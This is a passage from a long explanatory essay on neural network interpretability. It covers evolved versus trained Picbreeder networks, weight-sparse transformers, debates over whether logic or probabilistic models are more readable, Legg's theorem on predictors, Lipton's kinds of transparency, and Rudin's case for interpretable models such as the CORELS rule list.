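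One objection is that the trained networks might look orderly if we read them along different directions, as the three features on two neurons suggest. Kumar and colleagues checked this in two ways. They redrew the trained skull network's activity along its principal components, the directions in which it varies most, and found slightly more order, but far less than in the evolved network. They also changed weights along random directions, and the images still lost their structure, whereas the evolved skull kept its symmetry. The disorder also appeared in networks that used only ReLU, so it did not depend on the unusual mix of functions in Picbreeder networks.

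This is good evidence that training can fail to find an orderly solution even when one exists. It does not show how rare such solutions are, since the researchers knew of one in each case only because Picbreeder had already found it. The experiment also covers only three of the thousands of interesting images that Picbreeder users found, and the researchers judged order and disorder mostly by eye. They chose which weight changes to show in the paper, although they published the full set. Each network had to reproduce just one image, so there was no benefit to treating symmetry as a general rule. Training on many skulls might lead to a more unified network, a possibility that Kumar and colleagues raise but did not test.

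The two processes also differed in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. In Picbreeder, people did the selecting, there was no fixed target, and the networks grew over time. The visitors saw only the images, so they couldn't select orderly networks directly, but people like symmetry, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry long before anything that resembled a skull. Kumar and colleagues explicitly decline to blame gradient descent itself. They cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, who gave Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm fixed images to reproduce, with no people guiding it. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target may matter more than the algorithm.

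The evidence that large language models are fractured in the same way is weaker. When Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When they gave it 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times. They infer that the model used different mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4, its successor, gets such sums right, and they acknowledge that its mechanisms may have become unified or may just cover more cases. But if a model can behave perfectly while its internals are disordered, researchers can't tell which is true from correct answers alone and have to examine the internals.

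The difference may also have practical effects. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that orderly networks are better at retaining what they have learned when further training alternates between tasks, but it notes that there is no general method for producing such networks. For complex images, the experiment had to use networks from Picbreeder again.

### Whether search can favour readable parts

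Several commenters on Flint's essay thought he had underestimated search. One noted that an animal has a tube for food to pass through, bones for structure and muscles to pull on them. If they had known only that animals consist of trillions of microscopic machines and are the result of a search, they wrote, they would have expected the inside of an animal to be completely unintelligible. Another argued that separate parts make search more effective, because a change to one part leaves the others alone, and expected deep learning to produce fairly modular systems too.

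Flint had already conceded part of this. He wrote in his essay that natural selection presumably favors organisms that we can divide into parts, because a genome holds limited information. In reply to the comments, he said that modularity is not enough and that people also need stories about what the parts do. Another commenter agreed that organs make sense at the large scale, but thought that medicine soon runs into things nobody understands and that much of it is still trying treatments to see what helps.

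The biological examples show that a search can produce recognisable parts that nobody specified, but it is less clear that backpropagation tends to do so. Mutations are random, so a mutation is less likely to cause widespread damage if an organism's parts are fairly separate. Backpropagation calculates how every weight affects the loss and adjusts all the weights together. It can therefore compensate in one place for a change in another, and may gain less from separate parts.

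However, trained language models are not uniformly tangled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that individual neurons in a language model provide as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder does. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to re-express a model's activity using a small number of active units at a time, in the hope that these will be easier to interpret. When a few neurons account for a behaviour, researchers still have to work out what those neurons do, but they have fewer to study. Researchers have also reverse-engineered parts of other ordinary networks. So the second premise may be true of whole networks but exaggerate how hard it is to understand part of one.

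### Training with most weights at zero

If networks are opaque because nothing in training favours readable ones, engineers could add a constraint that does. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next piece of Python code. The training was ordinary except that after each update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened this limit gradually until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then have only a few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept across many neurons.

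To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of internal components and the connections between them) that could still perform the task well. They fixed every component outside the circuit at its average value, so that it carried no information about the particular input. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predict code equally well.

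One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron is active for both kinds of quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that passes information between positions in a text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the position where the quotation has to close, and the model then produces the matching mark. Removing the few components of such circuits from an otherwise intact model severely harms its performance on the tasks.

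Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a mistake. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This result is impressive by Flint's standard of accuracy, since the researchers used their explanation of the averaging to predict a surprising behavior before they saw it.

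Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Leo Gao, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls this "a terrible cost". With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger sparse models did better on both counts, but the researchers had not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They consider sparse models unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

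The explanations also have limits. The researchers worked out only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several components that also did other things. More worryingly, Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated the main results and presented evidence that the circuits are not faithful to what the model computes. This could happen if the search for a small circuit finds a way to do the task that the full model does not use. Gao and colleagues accept that fixing components at their average values is an imperfect test. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks at single weights instead and concludes that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, which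 is not true of dense models.

Gao and colleagues trained both the sparse and the dense models with backpropagation, without specifying what the intermediate stages should compute. The main difference was a constraint on the weights, which was enough to make the circuits much smaller. If these results hold up, they undermine any version of the complaint that treats backpropagation, or end-to-end training in general, as enough to make a model as opaque as usual.

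Flint's argument still holds, because it applies only when nobody is trying to produce a comprehensible network. But its third premise describes how engineers usually set up training, which they could change. They have a strong reason not to, because the one constraint tested here requires at least a hundred times as much computation. Nobody has shown that every constraint favouring readable networks must require this much. Gao and colleagues think there is considerable room to make theirs more efficient, but they also acknowledge that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that defy simple description. In that case, some of the opacity would come from the task, and a better training procedure could not remove that part.

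### Whether the story has to be the reason

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, responded to Flint's essay by asking whether an artifact works because of the story about it or because of the evaluation that selected it. Suppose a programmer reasons that a list must be sorted once no neighbouring numbers are in the wrong order, and writes a program that swaps such pairs until none remain. The program works because that reasoning was correct. A trained sorting network works because training changed whatever weights gave wrong answers. Someone might later find the same reasoning in the network, but that reasoning would have played no part in making the network.

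Christiano acknowledged that the line between design and evaluation is blurred. People usually design something, test it and revise it a few times, so both contribute to making it work. Another commenter pointed out that people relied on evaluation long before machine learning. Farmers bred plants and animals for 10,000 years with very little design, and doctors developed the smallpox vaccine before anyone had a clear concept of a virus.

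By this distinction, the sparse transformers are still products of search. The researchers made them easier to describe, but training selected the models because they predicted code well, and the explanation about quotation marks came afterwards. Christiano thought that even if a procedure searched for a model and a helpful explanation together, the explanation would play no part in why the model works, and that this might be just as bad for safety.

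Flint replied that an air conditioner's instruction manual isn't what makes it work, either, and that what matters is whether the manual accurately describes how the machine works. But he agreed that searching for models and stories together would fail, because he saw no way for a search procedure to tell a true story from a false one. He hoped instead for a process that builds the model piece by piece and the story alongside it.

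Flint's reply fits his own sorting example. If he extracted a program from the trained network, then proved that the program sorts every list and that the network follows it, he would have as much reason to trust the network as one he had designed, even though the proof came after training. How a network was made matters more before anyone has found such an account of it. A designer who builds from a correct account knows that a true and simple one exists, while someone who trains a network has to find out whether there is one.

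## Whether other kinds of AI would be easier to read

Blaming end-to-end training for opacity makes sense only if some other method could produce a readable system that does the same job. Critics usually have in mind logic, in which a program reasons from written rules, or probabilistic models, which calculate how likely one thing is given others. Another candidate is program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits the data.

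When the data come as a table whose columns mean something to people, simple models that people can read, such as short lists of rules, often perform about as well as neural networks, according to Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). The dispute is about harder jobs, such as recognising objects in photographs or writing text. Much of it took place on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers post and debate essays.

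### Taking the labels off

John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argued that the alternatives are no easier to interpret. His example was the kind of diagram that the computer scientist Judea Pearl popularized, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery.

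A small model of rain, a sprinkler and wet ground illustrates this. Suppose it rains on 20 percent of days, the sprinkler runs on 50 percent of days regardless of the weather, and the ground is wet whenever at least one of these happens. The ground stays dry on 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent of days, so it is wet on 60 percent. If the ground is wet, the chance that it rained is 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or one in three. If we then learn that the sprinkler ran, the chance of rain drops back to one in five, because the sprinkler already explains the wet ground. People reason about wet ground in much the same way, so the model looks easy to understand.

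Wentworth's test is to replace the labels with random strings:

| Original label | Random string | A different subject | Share of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | K7 | Hot bedroom | 20% |
| Sprinkler | Q2 | No exercise | 50% |
| Wet ground | X9 | Bad night's sleep | 60% |

Every calculation comes out the same whichever column of names we use. If X9 is on, there is a one in three chance that K7 is on, and this drops to one in five if Q2 is on too. The computer never uses the meanings of the words, so the label "rain" doesn't show that the node tracks rain. To check, someone would have to compare the node with the weather over many days, just as a researcher who suspects that a neuron detects trees has to test it on photographs. Wentworth thought that interpretability is about connecting a model's internals to things outside it, and that we are no better at this for logical and probabilistic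 models than for neural networks. He even suggested that neural networks have an advantage, because their lack of reassuring labels makes our ignorance obvious.

Even with the labels removed, anyone can still see that X9 depends on K7 and Q2, and how. One commenter thought that the alternatives are much better than neural networks for following how a model's parts interact, but similar for knowing what the parts refer to. Another made a related argument about the procedure that draws conclusions from such a diagram. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running this procedure on some huge diagram inside it, they would consider this great progress, even if they couldn't read the diagram. People who use the diagram directly know from the start that this procedure is being run. Wentworth replied that he at least partly accepted this argument.

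Alex Khripin, another commenter, described a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. He called it interpretable because anyone can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Someone replied that it is *not* interpretable, because reading it as a tree detector is a mistake. The two agreed about what the detector does, but Khripin wanted to know how it works and when it will fail, while the person replying required its output to match whether trees are present. By Khripin's standard, Pomerleau's steering network became interpretable once Pomerleau found out that it relied on grass.

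Labels can also be real evidence of what a variable represents. Khripin pointed out that in a conventional system, a "season" node might take its value from a calendar and a "sprinkler" node from a sensor on the valve. The label then describes a connection that somebody built and that others can inspect. Wentworth answered this sort of objection by saying that variables in large hand-written programs often stop matching what they supposedly represent, which is how many ordinary bugs arise. He acknowledged that the problem is much worse in an automatically generated system than in a hand-written one of the same size. But he didn't think this favored the alternatives to deep learning, because people can't write a system by hand that does what deep learning does. He thought it was fairer to compare neural networks with probabilistic models that are also *learned*.

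### Training each part for its own job

One reply accepted that comparison but distinguished between two ways to optimise a system. Engineers can optimise each part to do a job that people have defined, relying on human reasoning about how the parts fit together, or they can optimise the whole system end to end.

Suppose the sprinkler node in our diagram gets its value from a camera pointed at the garden, and the gardener sometimes uses a hose, which has no node. If an engineer trained the sprinkler node separately to match the sensor on the valve, it would stay off on hose days, and the model would wrongly predict dry ground. If the engineer instead trained the whole model to predict whether the ground is wet, the sprinkler node would tend to switch on whenever the camera showed a hose, because this corrects the output. The model would be more accurate, but the node labelled "sprinkler"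 would now mean "sprinkler or hose". Khripin made a similar point about a valve sensor that sometimes breaks. End-to-end training might produce a system that usefully overrides the sensor, but people could find it hard to tell when it did.

This supports part of the black box complaint. The end-to-end objective changed the node's meaning, and it would have done so in the same way whether the model was a neural network or a causal diagram. Training a part separately doesn't guarantee its meaning either, since the camera might learn to detect the long shadows of early morning, when the sprinkler usually runs. But the engineer can at least test it against a target. The commenter who drew the distinction thought separate training could let people scale a system up further before it became dangerous, though the system might perform much worse. Wentworth agreed that it makes a quantitative difference,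 and the commenter agreed that for learned probabilistic models the difference is mostly one of degree.

### Learned programs that people can read

On the same page, two researchers gave examples of learning systems that remain readable. One, who works on probabilistic programming, cited a 2015 system by Lake and colleagues that learns programs for drawing handwritten characters. Another example, a 2019 method by Saad and colleagues, learns programs that describe how a quantity changes over time. People can inspect those programs to judge whether the quantity rises steadily, repeats in cycles or suddenly changes course. The programs are readable because the designers restricted the search to components that people already understand.

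The other, a program-synthesis researcher, cited Deep3, a system that could match the best character-by-character language models of its day, and Osbert Bastani's work on approximating trained models with decision trees. A sceptic doubted that a decision tree approximating GPT-3 would be very interpretable. As with the million-node loan tree, you could trace any one decision but would struggle to predict the tree's behaviour in new circumstances. The researcher thought that being able to trace a decision is already an advantage over neural networks, and noted that people could make the same criticism of any large piece of software.

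Zach Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* treats neural network training as a search for programs. Furman describes the essay as a synthesis of ideas already widespread among researchers at leading AI companies. A critic objected that "program synthesis" is an established term for techniques that search *constrained* spaces of programs. If Furman is right, neural networks and the systems of Lake and Saad all learn programs, and the difference is that people chose what the programs in Lake's and Saad's systems could be made of.

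It is unclear how far this approach can go. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was willing to believe that a program for drawing characters is readable. But he worried that the research was heading towards a learned model of the whole world, covering everything from the usual colour of tyres to which technique to try on a type of maths problem. He thought such a model might be a billion times more complicated. The probabilistic programming researcher replied that large readable models already exist, such as the Unity game engine and Pixar's software for simulating light, even if they are too complex for any one person to understand. But people designed those models, and the researcher conceded that program synthesis is only beginning to reproduce the human ability to do so.

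Byrnes also tried to say when Wentworth's claim is true. Suppose a problem takes N unlabelled parameters to solve with deep learning and M to solve with probabilistic programming, where M is smaller. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic program is more interpretable. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. The ratio is a thousand to one in both cases, so a reduction of that size matters only if it makes the model small enough for a person to understand. Byrnes thought a better title for the post would have made the point that logical and probabilistic systems can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

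Another commenter doubted that M would usually be much smaller, arguing that flexible probabilistic programs generally need about as many parameters as neural networks. The commenter thought a model could be far smaller only if people understood the process well enough to constrain it tightly, as in some physics experiments, or if the data were so noisy that a simple model captured everything worth capturing.

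*Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* argues that pushing deep learning gently towards readable forms has almost no effect, while pushing hard severely impairs the system. Its estimate of how much efficiency is lost to useful sparsity is in the same range as that of Gao and colleagues, and it considers searching for symbolic programs even less promising. It allows that someone might still find a setting in between that makes a system usefully more interpretable without impairing it so badly.

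### Whether the subject is to blame

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, argued that people who want a substantially more readable alternative are probably chasing something that doesn't exist. The title refers to the large blocks of numbers in which neural networks store their weights. The essay gives three reasons to think we will not find anything much better:

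- General intelligence probably requires a great many simple units connected together. Intelligent animals have brains like this, and decades of specialised software for tasks like translation and image classification lost to neural networks within a few years.
- Of the systems of this kind that we know are possible, matrices are the easiest to study. Brain cells fire at different times, and simply measuring the strength of one connection can be a major undertaking.
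- The difficulty comes mostly from what the model has to learn. People can write about anything that exists or could exist, so a model that predicts text well has to represent an enormous amount, whatever it is made of.

1a3orn therefore predicted that any model able to predict text as well as GPT-4 would be very hard to interpret at first. Nobody has built a readable model that predicts text that well. This fits the prediction but doesn't prove it, because far more people have worked on neural networks than on other kinds of AI.

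The subject can't be the whole explanation, however. The two skull networks that Kumar and colleagues compared draw the same picture using the same architecture, but one is much more orderly than the other. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits in sparse transformers than in equally capable dense ones. One commenter who accepted 1a3orn's main claim objected that superposition and "janky representations" are difficulties with the models themselves. 1a3orn agreed that the essay had made interpretability sound too easy.

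Another commenter asked readers to imagine that very skilled programmers had written a chatbot as capable as ChatGPT by hand in Python. It would run a chess engine when asked to play chess, and it would have a list of facts, including that penguins live in Antarctica. If you changed that entry to Canada, penguins would start to appear in its poems about Canada and disappear from those about Antarctica. Any part of this program could be readable, even though it covered as much as ChatGPT does. The list would be long because there are many facts about the world, but each fact could still be stored separately. Nobody knows whether such a program is possible, or how to find it without writing it all by hand.

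A related objection was that 1a3orn's position is partly self-contradictory. In the essay, 1a3orn is optimistic about interpreting neural networks, but fully interpreting one would mean turning it into something like a conventional program that people can read. A readable equivalent must therefore exist, and people can reasonably wish researchers had looked for it directly.

The reply was that a program can exist without anyone being able to find it directly. Any network built from ReLU units is equivalent to some decision tree, though perhaps an extremely large one. Yet for many tasks, an algorithm that learns decision trees might not find that tree in any practical amount of time. The objector answered that an interpretation is the actual algorithm that training found, not just any equivalent one. If a blind search can find that algorithm, people who understood the subject should be able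 to find it in fewer steps. Someone else pointed to chess, where programmers wrote readable rules for evaluating positions that worked reasonably well until neural networks replaced them. This commenter thought the rules would have kept improving without neural networks, but conceded that progress would have been slower.

The black box complaint holds only if another method would have found a readable equivalent, not merely if one exists. If the only practical way to get a readable program with GPT-4's ability is to train a network and then interpret it, end-to-end training is a necessary step towards getting that program. The chess example suggests that people can make progress without end-to-end training in some fields, but the chess programs made that way were weaker, and we don't know how good they would have become.

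### Restricting how people build a system

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, remarked on the billions of inscrutable floating-point numbers that make up a modern AI system. In 2025 Byrnes asked what he would have preferred. If programmers wrote facts such as "tires are usually black" directly into the code, there would be so many facts, with so many exceptions (muddy tires don't look black), that the code would be too long to understand. If the system learned such facts itself, its learning algorithm might be short and clear, but GPT-3's was fairly simple too, and the trained model is still inscrutable. Replacing the matrices with an unlabelled causal diagram of the same size wouldn't help either, since a line in it would read something like "Node 484280985 connects to Node 687664334 with weight 0.034".

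One answer came from security engineering, where people generally make a complex artifact secure by restricting how they build it, rather than building it freely and securing it afterwards. For example, a programmer can easily write code that is certain to stop, but may be unable to tell whether an arbitrary program from the internet ever will. This argument resembles Flint's case for design over search, but it requires guarantees only about particular properties. A system could meet that standard even if nobody understood most of what it had learned.

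The commenter used the Collatz conjecture to illustrate how hard it can be to obtain such guarantees afterwards. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has proved it. The commenter first said that we can't prove even minimal things about this process, but withdrew the claim when someone pointed out that mathematicians have proved quite a lot about it. Computers have also checked every starting number up to 2^71, which includes every number that fits in the usual 64 bits. The example still shows that a rule can be short and easy to read even when nobody has managed to prove how it behaves in the long run.

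Other commenters thought Yudkowsky had wanted a system with separate, understandable modules, one for forming beliefs and another for choosing actions according to stated goals. The beliefs could be too numerous to read. Large language models have no such division, because their knowledge and decision-making are mixed in the same weights. But even a system with separate modules would have Wentworth's problem. A goal that mentions people has to refer to the learned model's representation of people, and someone has to check that this representation corresponds to actual people.

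### Short programs and complicated predictors

*Glass box learners want to be black box* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) discusses the hope of making AI safe by writing an elegant algorithm for intelligence. Wyeth thinks a fairly short algorithm is probably possible, but expects it to learn and modify itself until it looks like noise. He describes this view as "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification".

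One of his reasons comes from data compression. A compression program shortens a file by exploiting its patterns, so a file that nobody can compress further has no patterns left and looks random. If understanding something means compressing it, a system that understood a great deal might look like noise to an outsider. This may describe an ideal learner, but it probably doesn't describe existing networks. The trained skull network, for example, did not handle the symmetry of the skull just once, as a well-compressed network would have.

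Wyeth also relied on a theorem from Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). The theorem is about predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each symbol before seeing it. A sequence's complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and a predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program for that predictor. A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn *every* sequence of complexity up to n must have complexity of at least about n.

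The proof constructs a sequence that defeats a given predictor. Take a predictor that guesses 0 at the start and afterwards repeats the last symbol it saw. We make the first symbol 1, because it guesses 0. It then guesses 1, so we make the second symbol 0, and so on:

1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...

The predictor is wrong every time, even though the sequence is very simple. For any predictor, we can generate a sequence it always gets wrong using only the predictor's own program and a short instruction to output the opposite of each prediction, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, and a predictor that never fails on sequences up to a high level of complexity must itself be complex.

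Legg's theorem doesn't show that AI must become harder to interpret as it gets better, although one participant in the 2025 discussion drew that conclusion. The theorem applies to predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity, and a predictor can be useful without that ability. Even a program that always guesses 0 can learn sequences of any complexity, as long as they eventually consist only of 0s. More importantly, Legg also proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence that some program generates within a time limit, and the limit is generous enough to cover anything we could compute in practice. The sequences that require complex predictors are therefore practically impossible to compute. The short predictor is far too slow to use, because it tries every program up to an ever greater length. A practical predictor might still have to be complex to be fast, but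 that would need a different proof.

The result also depends on which program we count as the predictor. Legg measured a predictor's complexity before it had received any of the sequence. For a language model, the predictor at that stage might be the training program, which is short. Wyeth instead applied the theorem to the trained model, which is complicated, arguing that it goes on learning from the text users give it.

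Legg measures complexity by length, which is a poor measure of readability. The imaginary Python chatbot would be enormous, but a person could open it at the entry on penguins and understand that entry. Legg did argue that very complex predictors would be hard to analyse mathematically. He also proved that beyond a certain complexity, no proof within a given formal system can establish that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level of complexity. This limits what anyone can prove about the predictor's power, but it would hold even if every line of its code had a clear and accurate comment.

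## Models simple enough for a person to follow

The simplest definition of interpretability is that a person can follow how a model gets from its input to its output. But "follow" can mean different things. Someone could follow any single entry in the imaginary Python chatbot without being able to keep the whole program in mind. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton complained that researchers often called a model interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished three kinds of transparency.

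A model has *simulatability* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters in a reasonable time, though Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective. *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For instance, one question in a decision tree might pick out patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150. *Algorithmic transparency* is about the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model reaches a unique solution, even on unseen data, but they have no such guarantee for modern deep learning.

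Lipton contrasted all three kinds of transparency with post hoc explanation, which gives people useful information about a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. For example, a program that classifies a tumour as malignant might display similar tumours from its training data as an explanation. People's explanations of their own decisions are similar, since the brain may make a decision by one process and explain it by another. In Lipton's view, humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. Post hoc methods let engineers keep an accurate but opaque model, though he warned that their explanations can be plausible but misleading.

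### A linear model that nobody can follow

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. People often cite it as the standard example of an interpretable model. Suppose a bank builds one to predict who will miss a payment, using 5,000 inputs that its engineers made by combining and transforming account records. One input is the logarithm of a customer's spending on Tuesdays divided by their average balance over the previous quarter.

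This model is algorithmically transparent, because training has a single best solution as long as no input is redundant. But it is not simulatable, because a person who took ten seconds over each multiplication would need about 14 hours to check the model's output for one customer. It isn't decomposable either, because nobody has an intuition about what a weight of −0.37 on the Tuesday ratio means. Lipton pointed out that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs like these to compete with neural networks, while networks tend to use raw inputs that people can at least recognise.

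The two-weight network used earlier to illustrate backpropagation is simulatable but lacks algorithmic transparency, because its training has no unique solution. The million-node loan tree is decomposable if each of its questions makes sense, but a person can simulate it only for one applicant at a time.

Even a weight on a familiar input can mislead. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicts flu risk from vaccination and other facts about a patient. If the model has no input for old age, vaccination may partly stand in for it, and may appear from its weight to raise the risk. Adding age as an input could reverse the weight's sign. Lipton concluded that no model is interpretable just because of its type, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

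### Rudin's case for following the model itself

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that if a post hoc explanation matched a black box perfectly, we could use the explanation and throw the black box away. An explanation that doesn't match perfectly must be wrong in some cases, and people may not know which ones. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong 10 percent of the time.

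Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It requires more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. If each entry has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS also doesn't factor in how serious the current charge is. Judges have to allow for that themselves, and she suspects that many don't know they have to.

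She compares it with a list of rules that a learning algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts whether police will arrest someone within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
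4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Tom, an invented defendant, is 22 and has two prior offences. He is too old for the first rule, but the second applies, so the list predicts that police will arrest him. If he were 24 with the same record, it would predict no arrest. Tom's lawyer could work this out in seconds, then point out that the list leaves out Tom's new job, or ask whether two years of age should matter so much.

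Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS are equally accurate on the Broward County data, with similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests. She doesn't give percentages, so we can't tell how accurate either one is. The comparison is also weak evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is better evidence for her view. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but an interpretable model performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

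To find such a list, CORELS looks for the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is a penalty that the user chooses. Suppose λ is 0.01. A three-rule list that is wrong about 35 percent of people scores 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.38, while an eight-rule list that is wrong about 33 percent scores 0.33 + 0.08 = 0.41, so the shorter list wins. An extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. Like the sparse transformers at OpenAI, these rules come from a search with a constraint that favours readability. Searches of this kind can be very hard, but CORELS found the best possible list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

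### Many models that fit the same data

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, and gives a technical reason to expect some simple models to be accurate. When data is limited, many models are usually almost as accurate as the best one. She calls this group the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably contains at least one model that people can follow.

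Suppose the best model is right about 680 of 1,000 defendants, and we accept any model that is right about at least 670. Age, prior offences and employment history tend to go together, so one model might reach 670 using age and offences while another uses employment. With so many models able to reach 670, one of them may well be a short list of rules. As evidence, Rudin points out that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same table of data. She presents the argument as a theory, and a large set of acceptable models could still contain only complicated ones.

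The argument has the awkward consequence that two equally accurate lists can disagree about Tom, perhaps because one puts the age cut-off at 23 and the other at 21. Reading the list tells him why it predicts his arrest, but not why the court should use that list instead of the other. Rudin considers the choice an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes the most sense to them. She also acknowledges that the variables in a purely predictive model needn't cause what it predicts.

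Her argument is weaker for images. A single pixel means almost nothing by itself, unlike a column in a criminal record, and Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm affects accuracy when the data are pixels or sound files. If deep networks are much more accurate than all other models, the Rashomon set may contain only deep networks. She does not discuss language models, but they seem to present the same difficulty, because what a word contributes to a text depends on the words around it.

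For images, Rudin recommends building a more readable step into the network. She and her colleagues added a layer that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, called prototypes. The network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. It adds up the weighted similarities to reach its answer, so this explanation describes part of the real computation. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. However, a person can follow only the last step. The layers below still determine what counts as similar, so we may see that the network matched two heads without knowing whether it used their shape, their colour or the background.

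*Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, a review of methods for studying genes, counters that many interesting problems are beyond models simple enough for people to follow. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Lipton similarly warned against giving up predictive power just to satisfy institutions that distrust new methods.

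Rudin responds that she has worked on many high-stakes applications and has yet to find one that needs a complete black box. She also thinks that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss a benefit of interpretability. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on the same data. The team gained far more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and starting again, and its most accurate models were simple.

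The two sides could mostly settle this by trying both kinds of model on each problem. Rudin suggested a law that would make companies do this by barring them from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. A weaker version would require anyone who introduced a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

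### Testing whether visible models help

Rudin's argument assumes that people who can follow a model will make better use of it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Participants estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model.

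In the first experiment, some participants had a model that used two facts about each apartment, and others had one that used eight. Half of each group could see the model's formula, while the other half saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions (to the nearest $100,000, with one exception), so the groups differed almost entirely in how the researchers presented the model. A fifth group had no model. The two-fact formula was

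price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

After practising on ten apartments, each participant guessed what the model would predict for another twelve, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Participants who could see the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, as the researchers had expected. But they followed those predictions no more closely than participants who had the eight-fact model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

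The researchers had also invented an apartment to make the model fail. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, so the formula gave

$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000.

The same apartment with one bathroom would come to $816,000. Few buyers would pay another $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment, so a sensible person should go well below the model's figure. The participants who could see a formula lowered it *less* than those who couldn't. The other experiments investigated why:

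| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to typical US prices | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about the unusual layout | People corrected it less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

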